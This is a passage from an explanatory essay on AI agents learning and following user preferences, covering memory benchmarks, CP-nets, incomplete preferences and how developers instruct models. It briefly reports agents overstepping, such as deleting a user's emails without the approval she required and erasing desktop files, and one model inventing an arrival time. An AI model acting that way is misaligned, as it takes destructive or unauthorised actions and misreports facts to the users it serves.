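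Ruth can also read her list in a minute and fix a line that is wrong. She could not do this with the weights of a reward model, and would have trouble even noticing that one was wrong.

The other large advantage is that a developer can enforce some rules in code. The researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails had told it to wait for her approval, but an instruction in words works only if the model follows it. If the harness blocks every deletion without a recorded approval, the rule holds even when the model misreads or ignores the instruction. AI Engineer adds that such limits must apply across everything an agent is doing at once. If Ruth allows $400 a month for small purchases and her agent is running two errands, it could spend $400 on each unless both count against the same total.

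Code needs a definite test, though, so a programmer enforcing the 8 p.m. rule has to choose between scheduled and actual departure, and between Boston time and local time at the airport. Those choices settle in advance, perhaps wrongly, whether the rule blocks the delayed flight. The check would also block the flight to the hospital unless someone had given Ruth a way to override it.

### Which preferences text can carry

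In *Harness Evolution as Learning*, Gan, Gong and Liu (2026) tested how much of a user's list of preferences an agent can follow from text alone. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and did everyday tasks in simulated apps for messages, payments and music. The simulated user had preferences that a program could check, and the researchers compared how often the agent violated preferences that applied in each of five set-ups.

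- No memory: the agent received nothing about the user.
- Stated: the agent's input contained an explicit description of the preference.
- From history: the input contained information drawn from the user's past activity.
- Checker: software rejected an action that broke the preference and made the agent try again, without supplying the right answer.
- Code: software computed the answer itself or rewrote the relevant part of the action.

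Stating preferences in text worked well for simple matters of form. Without memory, the agent never ended text messages with the user's first name or wrote payment notes in the user's format. Once the preferences were in its input, violations fell to 0% for the name and 7% for the notes. Stating preferences worked much less well for three others that required counting or looking back through records.

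| Preference | Violations when stated | With a checker | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a checksum based on the message's character count | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Pay with the card the user habitually uses | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| Keep a running total of payments to each recipient | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Information from history cut violations of the running total to 22% and helped with the card, but it didn't reliably solve any of the three problems. The checksum tests exact computation, and real users are unlikely to want one. Running totals are more realistic. Ruth's limit of two trips a month is a running total, and a counter in the harness would do the same job as the three-state reward machine. A user who wrote down which card to use would probably have had far less trouble with the card problem.

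Gan and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. They assume that text can only make a model more or less likely to use behaviours it already has, while code can change an action after the model proposes it. If the behaviour a user wants is outside the range that text can reach, no rewording will produce it. The assumption fits their agent, which was restricted to a fixed set of functions. An agent that can write and run its own code might do the counting itself, and newer models may count more reliably anyway. The study also tested only preferences that a program could check, so it provides little evidence about vaguer wishes like "nothing too early if I've had a bad week".

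The same study found that a longer list is not always a better one. With eight preferences to follow, the agent violated 77% of those that applied when its memory was empty and 20% when it held ten statements. With 20 to 150 statements, violations rose again, to between 25% and 27%, although every statement was about one of the eight preferences. The researchers account for this with a trade-off. Suppose an agent learns L statements about d preferences from n pieces of feedback, each correct with probability 1/2 + γ. When L is no larger than n, its expected shortfall compared with a perfect agent is at most

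max(0, d − L)/d + L exp(−2γ²⌊n/L⌋)

where ⌊n/L⌋ is the number of pieces of feedback available for each statement, rounded down. The first term is the share of preferences the list leaves out, which shrinks as the list grows. The second covers mistaken statements and grows, because each statement has less evidence behind it. With eight preferences and 100 pieces of feedback that are 90% reliable, the bound is 0.50 for four statements, 0.17 for eight and 0.41 for ten. This is only an upper limit, and it may not be the right explanation for the experiment, where the longer lists reused statements from a fixed pool. Simple clutter could have caused the rise as well.

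The statements in that test came from earlier interactions and complaints, not from anyone writing them by hand. In a further test, Gan and colleagues gave several existing methods 24 interactions to build their own memories or checks for five preferences. The agent violated 88% of the applicable preferences with no memory and 7% with a full written description. The two best methods ended near 48%, with most of their progress in the first six interactions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the feedback left out details needed for two of the five preferences. Still, Ruth would do well to read any list her agent writes for her. The researchers illustrate what can go wrong with a complaint about a missing signature that becomes a demand for the user's full name and a new rule about politeness.

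### How Anthropic and OpenAI tell models to read a request

Ruth's list reaches the model as text, so its effect also depends on how the developer has trained the model to read instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on this. Both documents cover how a model should treat everyone, and Ruth's rules apply in addition to them.

Anthropic introduced the current constitution in January 2026 with *Claude's new constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith give two reasons for preferring judgment to rules. They think Claude is capable enough to be trusted with judgment, as an experienced professional is, and that unexplained rules generalize badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. They favour firm rules where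 errors would be severe, where a model's judgment may not be robust, or where a lack of commitments would invite manipulation.

For an individual request, they ask Claude to read what the person asks for "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants "a word that means happy" may want several options, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the final goal behind the request. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should also follow "background desiderata", standards so obvious that the user might not mention them even if Claude asked about the goal, such as staying in the same programming language. For Ruth, one might be that the flight should leave from Boston. Claude should respect her right to make her own decisions while giving weight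 to her long-term wellbeing.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The Spec is now organized around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first, faithfulness to human intent, means prioritizing an understanding of what people actually want over following their words exactly. OpenAI still has a chain of command that ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

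OpenAI's updated Model Spec, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model that follows only the letter of its instructions fails in exactly the cases its users didn't foresee. But it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can raise the possibility of regret, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision not to send it. When a user leaves standards unstated, the Spec tells models to use past conversations and memories as evidence of what the user prefers (summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), without letting them override the details of the current request.

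Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a document about character, and thinks the contrast has widened. But for a request like Ruth's, they give nearly the same guidance. Under both, the model should avoid reading a request too literally or guessing too much about what the user wants, and should ask when the request is truly ambiguous. With the sister in hospital, an agent following either document would probably tell Ruth about the 8:40 flight despite the rule and let her decide. Neither makes clear what the agent should do if she doesn't answer and the last seats are selling. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases like this.

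The Spec also makes a distinction that Ruth could use in her own list. Users can override some of its principles only explicitly, while others, which OpenAI calls guidelines, are weak defaults that context alone can override. If Ruth marked the 8 p.m. rule as a guideline and her spending limit as something only she could lift, the agent would at least know which rule allows exceptions based on context.

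A wrong guess about intent can do serious damage. OpenAI (2025) gave an example in an earlier version of the Spec, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. When OpenAI tested its models against earlier versions of the Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those tests also cover tone and personality, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to break a booking rule. Still, a user with a spending limit that must never be exceeded would be wise to have it enforced in code.

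## Preferences that depend on the situation

Ruth's rule against flights after 8 p.m. had no conditions, so it failed on the night her sister went into hospital. An agent could avoid some such failures by storing each preference with the circumstances in which it holds. Computer scientists have had a precise notation for this since 1999, but building an agent that still retains the circumstances a few months later has proved harder.

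### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose Ruth's meeting in Chicago runs into a second day, so her agent also has to book a flight home and a hotel for the night before it. On work trips, she prefers an early flight home to a late one. Her preference about the hotel depends on the flight. She would rather stay by the airport before an early flight and in the centre before a late one.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores preferences like these without numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which the user names, for each feature, the other features that affect her preference about it. These are the feature's "parents". She then ranks the feature's possible values for every combination of its parents' values. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each parent to the feature that depends on it. Ruth's network has one arrow, from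 flight to hotel.

| Feature | Condition | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Flight home | None | Early over late |
| Hotel | Early flight | Airport over central |
| Hotel | Late flight | Central over airport |

Each line holds *ceteris paribus* (all else being equal). Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant only that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price. In the same way, "early over late" compares two trips with the same hotel. The agent can therefore rank Ruth's trips by changing one feature at a time.

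1. An early flight with the airport hotel beats an early flight with the central hotel, because she prefers the airport when she leaves early.
2. An early flight with the central hotel beats a late flight with the central hotel, because the hotel is the same and she prefers to leave early.
3. A late flight with the central hotel beats a late flight with the airport hotel, because she prefers the centre when she leaves late.

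This ranks all four trips. An agent that scored the flight and the hotel separately and added the two scores could not reproduce this ranking, because the airport hotel would need the higher score in step 1 and the lower one in step 3.

When the family visits her sister, Ruth would rather fly home late. Reversing that one line of the table gives a new order, from best to worst: late and central, late and airport, early and airport, early and central. An early flight with the central hotel drops from second place to last, even though her hotel preferences haven't changed.

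To book a trip, the agent checks Ruth's calendar to see what kind of trip it is, then follows the arrows. It picks the best flight, then the best hotel for that flight. If the early flights are full, it sets the flight to late and chooses the central hotel. This procedure takes one step per feature. Boutilier and colleagues proved that if the arrows never form a loop, it finds the best trip compatible with whatever is already fixed.

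### Trips the network cannot rank

A budget is harder to handle because it may rule out the best combination without fixing any single feature, so the agent has to compare the trips that remain. Suppose Ruth also prefers an aisle seat to a window seat on any flight. The network doesn't rank an early flight with a window seat against a late flight with an aisle seat, because no series of improvements to one feature at a time leads from one to the other. Ruth could prefer either, given what she has said.

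Arrows settle some of these trade-offs. An early flight with the central hotel goes against only her hotel preference, a late flight with the central hotel goes against only her flight preference, and step 2 puts the early flight ahead. In general, it is worse to go against a preference about a parent than one about a feature that depends on it. But the network doesn't always determine whether one failure at the top is worse than two further down. Say that Ruth likes to eat in when she stays at the airport and to go out when she stays in the centre. There are now eight possible trips, and the network ranks every pair except one:

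- a late flight, the central hotel and dinner out, which goes against her flight preference
- an early flight, the central hotel and dinner in, which goes against her hotel and dinner preferences.

Ruth may also disagree with step 2. If she is staying in the centre, she might rather leave late than get up at 4 a.m. to reach the airport. Her flight preference would then depend on the hotel, and her hotel preference on the flight. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, and also meat with red wine and fish with white. These preferences are consistent, but no CP-net without a loop can express them.

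Other loops are inconsistent. Ruth might want the airport hotel if her flight is early and the central hotel if it is late, but also want a late flight if she stays at the airport hotel and an early one if she stays at the central hotel. The agent could then "improve" her trip four times and end up where it began. Even "I don't mind when I fly" contradicts her wish for a hotel that suits the flight if the agent takes it to mean that she is indifferent between the flights for any given hotel.

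A CP-net saves a lot of work when each feature depends on only a few others. If no feature depends on more than two others, 40 lines are enough to cover all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. But a feature that depends on ten others would need 1,024 lines by itself.

Comparing two trips also gets harder as the number of features grows. When every feature has at most one parent, the time needed grows with the square of that number. Boutilier and colleagues proved that comparison is NP-complete for some loop-free networks in which features have several parents, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that comparison is PSPACE-complete when loops are allowed, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

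These results matter less for picking a trip than they may seem to. If the network has no loops, an agent can quickly sort any list of trips into an order that fits everything Ruth has said, and the network will never rank another trip on the list above the top one. But the order may include guesses. To find out whether it is guessing about two particular trips, and so perhaps should ask her, the agent has to solve the hard problem. A computer can do this easily for a few features and a dozen flights. Getting Ruth to fill in the tables is probably the bigger obstacle.

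### When the other options matter

CP-nets and ordinary utility functions rank two hotels the same way whatever else is available. The economist Amartya Sen argued that sensible people don't always choose like this. In one of his examples, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices look inconsistent if we describe the outcomes only as "apple" and "no apple", but she is being polite. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

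Ruth might have a similar habit when a client pays for her hotel. Offered rooms at $180 and $240, she takes the cheaper one because she doesn't want to book the most expensive room on the list. When a $400 room is also available, she takes the $240 one. No fixed scores for the three rooms fit both choices. An agent that learned her taste from long lists would book the $240 room from a short one, and she would look extravagant.

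The agent could fit both choices by treating the $240 room as two different outcomes, depending on whether it is the most expensive on offer, but it would then have less evidence about each outcome. Ruth can also learn about one option from the others on the list. She might be happy with a plain room in an unfamiliar hotel until she sees that the hotel also rents rooms by the hour.

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) added that people may care about how a choice is made, including who makes it. Ruth might be delighted if the client put her in the $400 room but embarrassed to have chosen it herself. The client would see a booking by her agent as her own, so the agent should probably be as modest as she is. It can't learn this from a history that lists only what she bought. It would also need to record the options she turned down and who was paying.

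### Files, searches and extracted notes

Language-model agents mostly keep records of past conversations and add parts of these to the model's input when a new request arrives. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three designs.

- A file read whole: a language model condenses older conversation into a text file, and the agent reads the entire file each time.
- Retrieval by similarity: the system stores every message unchanged, along with an embedding of it, and fetches the messages whose embeddings are closest to that of the new request.
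- Extracted memories: a language model turns conversations into short notes, and the system searches the notes. Mem0 and MemOS, two widely available memory systems, work roughly like this.

The agent can lose the context of a preference when it records the preference, retrieves it, or uses it. Suppose Ruth says, "No early flights when the children are coming." The model that writes the notes may shorten this to "dislikes early flights", which drops the condition. Or the system may store her whole sentence but respond to "Book me a trip to Chicago" by retrieving a message about a restaurant there instead. Even if the sentence reaches the model, the agent may still book an early flight for a trip with the children.

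### Four users over four months

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, MemPABench, to measure how often agents fail in these ways. It covers preferences about an agent's behavior, such as how much it explains, whether it asks before sending a message and whether it contacts the user unprompted. The benchmark indexes each preference by user, context (work or personal), attribute and time. For example, a user might want short answers at work but detailed ones at home. With 14 attributes and two contexts, each user has 28 settings at any moment.

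A language model played four simulated users, each of whom had 99 sessions with the agent over four months of simulated time. In 94 of those sessions, the agent ran errands with tools for email, calendars, flights and so on. The users never named their settings and only reacted to what the agent did. For example, when it texted someone without asking, one user told it to check with them before sending messages to other people. In each of the other five sessions, which were scripted, something the agent did had a bad consequence, and the user changed one preference.

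After the last session, the agent was given a new task for each of the 28 settings and had to rely only on its memory. The researchers combined four models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) with four memory systems and ran every test three times. They also tested each model without memory and, separately, with the correct setting stated in its input. The table gives averages over the four models. Its last two columns count only attributes whose settings differed between contexts or changed over time, and the agent scored only if it got both settings right.

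| Memory | Correct setting | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| File read whole | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval of raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Correct setting stated | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time, so the models by default did only slightly better than guessing. File memory raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 15.6. The three systems that search their memories added almost nothing.

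The searches rarely found anything useful. In a sample of the tests, the search-based systems gave the model an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, while file memory did so in 60 of 111. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder, and all four systems had stored the objection. When the agent later had to decide whether to contact that user unprompted, the raw-message system fetched the earlier reminder but not the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other past events. The agent with file memory saw the objection and stayed silent, while the other three contacted the user.

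This is probably because a request resembles earlier messages about the same people, tasks and dates more than a complaint about the agent's manner. Retrieval may therefore work better for Ruth's flight preferences. Li and colleagues note that on another benchmark, PERMA, agents with these kinds of memory correctly answered most questions about preferences of substance, such as a user's favourite topics.

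### Why file memory mixed up work and home

File memory scored best overall but lowest on getting both contexts right. On that measure it scored 7.4 points below having no memory, a difference that could be chance (95% interval from −17.1 to +1.4 points). The evidence is much clearer that file memory carried preferences from one context into the other. In 26.9% of the differing pairs, the agent used one context's correct setting in both contexts when that setting was not the model's default, compared with 6.0% without memory.

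In a personal session, one user asked the agent to handle one task at a time. The memory file recorded this under a general heading about procedure, without the context. When the same user corrected the agent at work, the file recorded the correction only as an exception for closely related items. The user wanted all topics at work dealt with in one organized reply, but agents running on three of the four models offered to take them one at a time in every repeat. Because the agent reads the whole file every time, it read the overly general entry at work too. Requiring a context field in each record would at least make the omission easier to notice.

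Carrying a preference over from one context to the other is often correct, which helps explain how the same system could have the best overall accuracy. Of the 56 combinations of user and attribute, 38 had the same setting at work and at home. For the other 18, an agent that used one context's setting everywhere would still be right half the time, but it would score zero on those pairs in the both-contexts column.

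File memory kept up with changes better than the other systems, but it was right both before and after a change only about a quarter of the time. An agent that always follows its default can't succeed on this measure, because the correct setting changes. The users explained their new preferences in words, which makes the test easier than noticing a gradual change in habits. Whether an agent should adopt every change it notices is a separate problem, especially if the agent helped cause it.

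### Right setting, wrong behaviour

When the researchers stated the correct setting, the models almost always selected it but didn't always act on it. A language model rated the agent's behaviour from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of at least 4 as a pass. For 25 of the 30 settings in use, the agent passed 95% of the time after selecting correctly. For the other five, the rate was 60%, with short answers at 50% and leaving out the reasoning behind an answer at 38%.

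In one test, HY4-Preview chose to hide its reasoning, and the surrounding software removed the explanation the model had put in a separate field, but the reply still gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". In another test, a user wanted the agent to ask for each missing fact in turn. The same model selected this setting but identified no missing facts and made up an arrival time for a calendar entry.

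Li and colleagues attribute such failures to the models' existing habits, such as saying too much and guessing when they should ask. Without memory, GPT-5.6-Sol chose detailed answers over short ones in all 24 tests. Habits also affected the choice of settings, where most errors on attributes that differed between contexts or changed over time matched the model's default.

Preferences about actions were harder than preferences about wording. Without memory, the agents chose correctly on 40.3% of tests about actions, slightly below the 44.4% expected from random choice, and on 56.6% of tests about replies. File memory raised accuracy to 54.3% for actions and 62.9% for replies. Errors about actions are more worrying for an agent with access to Ruth's email and bank card. Stronger models may not solve the problem either. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest general capability score of the three models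 with a listed score, but the lowest average accuracy across the memory systems.

### Users from television comedies

The four users were based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The researchers inferred most of the 112 settings from how the characters spoke and responded to others in the scripts, and chose 25 themselves, in some cases because the scripts contained no evidence. They changed names and places to stop models from recognizing the characters. Models that saw only the anonymized profiles guessed the settings correctly at close to the chance rate.

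The four users were characters from comedies, who have unusually definite habits, and they made their preferences clear. In a sample of sessions, human readers judged that the user's reactions conveyed the preference 99.3% of the time. Real users often don't mention small annoyances, so their agents would have less to learn from. But most preferences came up in only three sessions before the final tests, and a real user who corrects an agent every day might give it far more evidence. With only four users, it is hard to know how well the percentages would generalize.

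Some evidence from real people suggests that adapting to a user helps. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people and let it adapt to individuals from simple feedback. They treat adaptation to context, such as wanting different lighting in the bedroom and the living room, as one of five kinds of preference. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted over several sessions. However, they rated the assistant as a whole, so the ratings don't show how well it distinguished between contexts.

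MemPABench also simplifies real contexts by making every session either work or personal. If Ruth's family joins her on a work trip, a memory with separate headings for work and family would give the agent two conflicting preferences, one for an early flight home and one for a late flight.

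## Preferences that conflict and cannot be ranked

Suppose Ruth's agent has stored both preferences with their contexts, and correctly identifies that both apply to a work trip on which her family has joined her. It still has to book one flight home. The choice is easy if the early flight costs $10 less but would make the children miss their cousin's birthday party. Ruth cares about both the money and the party, but she would choose the late flight without hesitating. She may also be indifferent, as with two flights that leave at the same time, for the same price, on airlines she likes equally. A $5 discount on one of them would then decide it. The choice is hard when she prefers neither flight and a $5 discount on one wouldn't decide it.

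Economists call preferences incomplete when they leave some pairs of options unranked. Such preferences violate completeness, the first axiom of the utility theorem. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

### Three flights from Seattle

Suppose Ruth is flying home to Boston from a conference in Seattle. Her agent scores three flights from 0 to 10 on cost, rest and time with her family. Higher scores are better, and each point for cost is worth $30. The last two columns give weighted totals, with the weights listed in the order cost, rest, family time.

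| Flight | Cost | Rest | Family time | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overnight | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| B: morning, nonstop | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| C: morning, one stop | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

B beats C on all three scores, so the agent can drop C without knowing how much Ruth cares about each. It can't rule out A or B this way, because A is $120 cheaper while B is better for rest and family time. The usual solution is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second. If family time keeps its weight of 0.2, the winner changes from B to A when the weight on cost rises above about 0.47. Ruth might accept either set of weights as a fair description of her, and the agent may find no reason in anything she has said or done to choose 0.48 over 0.45.

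### Why it isn't a tie

The agent could treat A and B as equally good. The standard argument against this, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument, is based on what happens when one option gets slightly better.

1. Ruth prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers B with $5 off to B at full price.
3. She does not prefer B with $5 off to A.

If A and B were equally good for her, anything better than B would also be better than A, which contradicts the third step. So neither flight is better and they aren't equal either.

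According to Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better wouldn't settle the choice. Elson gives another example in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Katie, who lives in Sweden, can't decide between seeing polar bears in northern Canada and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Adding 5 kronor (about 50 euro cents) to the price of the Canada trip would hardly make Florida the better holiday.

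Defenders of completeness have often replied that "people, in the end, make choices", as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) puts it. Ruth will choose a flight, but if she takes A on some trips and B on others, she could either be indifferent between them or have what Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap. The only way to tell which is to change one of the options. If she is indifferent, any discount on one flight will make her prefer it, but if she has a preferential gap, a small discount won't.

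Suppose Ruth's weights could lie anywhere between the two sets in the table. Flight B would need to be more than $18 cheaper to be the better choice at every weight in that range, and flight A would need to be more than $45 cheaper. Any smaller discount leaves the two flights unranked.

### On a par, vague or unknown

Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Chang thinks that A and B may be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this at each step back up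 the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. This argument is hard to rely on because it has the same form as the sorites paradox, in which taking away one grain never stops a pile of sand from being a heap.

Elson thinks vagueness is enough to explain these cases. How bald a man is depends on the number, thickness and distribution of his hairs, and no exact "exchange rate" relates the three. Likewise, Ruth has no exact rate for trading dollars for sleep, so it is indeterminate whether A is better for her, B is better or they are equal. *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly argues that the argument in its title cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Rabinowicz doubts this in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. Elson shares Broome's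 conclusion but thinks there are decisive counterexamples to a principle Broome relies on.

Others, such as Donald Regan, see only ignorance. One flight is better for Ruth, or they are exactly equal, and nobody knows which.

The disagreement has practical consequences. If Regan is right, enough information about Ruth and the flights would settle the choice, and the agent only has to decide whether getting that information is worth the trouble. If Elson is right, the agent could learn everything about Ruth and still be left with a range of weights. Chang would also expect the range to remain, but adds that a person can commit herself to one of two options that are on a par, which gives her a reason to stick with it. Ruth makes no such commitment if her agent picks a flight at random.

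### Keeping several scores

An agent can represent a gap by keeping several utilities for each option instead of one. Flight A then has the vector (8, 3, 5) and no total. One option dominates another if none of its utilities is lower and at least one is higher. B dominates C, but A and B are undominated, so the agent keeps both.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes a more general version, which goes back to Aumann. The agent keeps a family of utility functions and ranks one option above another only when all of them agree. Each set of weights that Ruth might accept gives one function. The smaller the family, the more pairs the agent can rank. For example, a fourth flight that scores (9, 1, 5) is the cheapest, so no other flight dominates it. But its weighted scores under the two sets of weights in the table, 5.8 and 5.0, are both lower than A's, so it also scores lower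 than A under every set between them. An agent that knew Ruth's weights lay in that range could drop the fourth flight.

The agent still has to do something about A and B. Andersson and Hsieh describe Amartya Sen's distinction between optimizing, which requires an option at least as good as every other, and maximizing, which requires only that no other option is better. Ruth's agent can't optimize, but it can maximize by booking either flight. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, treat incomparability as a way to represent a person who lacks information and wants to keep several options open. Ruth's agent could also put off the decision, perhaps by booking a refundable ticket on B while she finds out how tired she will be.

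### Putting one concern first

A lexicographic ordering ranks the concerns instead of weighting them. The agent compares options on the most important concern and looks at the next one only to break a tie, as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match. If cost comes first, Ruth's order is A, B, C. If rest comes first, it is B, C, A. The method ranks every option, but an agent that put cost first would give up any amount of sleep to save a dollar. The method therefore suits only concerns that no lower-ranked concern should ever outweigh. For the rest, an agent could simulate bargaining between the concerns.

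Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an instruction to shut down should take priority over any amount of other goods. If Ruth tells her agent to stop, it should stop however much it could gain by finishing her errands. A fixed penalty for disobeying works only if it exceeds those gains, which grow with the number of errands. An infinite penalty would make it impossible to compare two plans that both incur it. A lexicographic ordering avoids both problems because the agent first compares plans by whether they obey the instruction, then ranks plans that tie by their ordinary utility. "Non-Archimedean" in the title means that no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one.

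Uncertainty makes strict priorities much harder to use. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" first, and took it literally, might refuse to drive out for coffee. If Ruth put "never miss a client meeting" first, her agent might fly her out three days early to remove the last small risk of a delay. "Stop when I tell you to" is better suited to being a strict priority, since it is usually clear whether the agent has obeyed.

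### Paying five dollars for nothing

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit them to take the agent's money. Chang described the basic trick in 1997, and it could work on Ruth's agent.

1. Ruth has a ticket for flight B. A travel site offers to swap it for flight A at no charge. She doesn't prefer B to A, so the agent may accept.
2. The site offers to swap A back for B, for a $5 fee. She doesn't prefer A to B with a $5 fee, so the agent may accept again.
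3. Ruth has the ticket she started with and $5 less.

The site can then repeat both offers. After 20 rounds she has paid $100 for nothing, although each swap looked acceptable when the agent made it. Economists call this a money pump. An agent that scored each flight with a single number would never pay to end up with the flight it started with.

Thornley replies that the agent need not accept both offers. In a cycle of strict preferences, the agent prefers to make every trade, but here it could refuse either one without acting against any preference. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Accepting A in the first step means turning down B. B with a $5 fee is worse than B, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps A. Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to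 act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, perhaps for months, and agents' memories are unreliable. It also makes the agent's choices depend on options that are no longer available. Two agents with the same preferences could hold the same ticket, receive the same offer and respond differently because one of them gave up a better ticket last week. Defenders of completeness can fairly object that this looks like letting a sunk cost affect the decision.

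Fares also change unpredictably, which is a bigger problem for a travel agent than for the proof. Suppose Ruth's agent passes up B at $280 on Monday, hoping for a lower fare. On Tuesday A has sold out, B costs $290, and the only other ticket is C. Both are worse than the ticket the agent turned down, so if it follows the policy literally, it buys neither and Ruth stays in Seattle. Thornley would answer that this happens because the agent didn't know the future fares, not because of its preferences. This is right, but no real agent knows future fares, so the policy needs an exception for surprises.

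An agent can also miss gains. Suppose it holds A and could swap it for B, then swap B for an improved version of A. If it trades only for things Ruth strictly prefers, it won't make the first swap, because she doesn't prefer B to A, and so it never gets the improvement. In a debate on *Why Not Subagents*, an essay by Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley proposed a broader rule that rejects a whole sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and compare it with the other options in the usual way.

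Each arbitrary choice may also restrict later ones, until the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences. Thornley accepted that this could happen once an agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, though perhaps only after a very long time. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that under a similar rule some sets of options stay unranked no matter how many choices the agent makes. If the agent foresaw every option that appears, its arbitrary choices don't fill in its preferences at all. For Ruth, a random pick in January could count against a good ticket in March. Broome thinks it isn't irrational for a person to end up worse off, as long as she disowns her earlier choice. Ruth's agent could at least ignore its old refusals when she says she has changed her mind.

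Risk causes a different difficulty. Suppose that Ruth has a ticket that scores 5 on everything, and an airline offers to move her to flight A or B, with equal chances of each. She doesn't prefer either flight to her own. But the average of their scores is (6, 5.5, 5.5), which beats her ticket on all three, so an agent that averages scores will take the gamble. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that such cases reflect a general conflict. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, the independence axiom conflicts with the plausible principle that a gamble is preferable only if at least one of its outcomes is preferable to some outcome of the alternative. The paper recommends giving up independence. Averaging the scores keeps it, so the agent's designer has to take a side too.

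### Forced choices that look like errors

Benavoli and colleagues focus mainly on how an agent learns about incomplete preferences. They use the assistance game, a simple model in which an agent has found an action that might improve on what a person would otherwise do. The agent can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can then approve the action or switch the agent off. Its only aim is to satisfy her preferences, which it learns from her choices. Deferring is always best if she chooses without error and the agent is uncertain about what she wants. It is never best if she makes errors and the agent is certain, because the agent then expects her answer to add only mistakes.

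Now suppose that the agent keeps asking Ruth to choose between A and B and doesn't let her answer that she can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person in this position combines two utilities using a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. Her chance of picking x over y is then approximately

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

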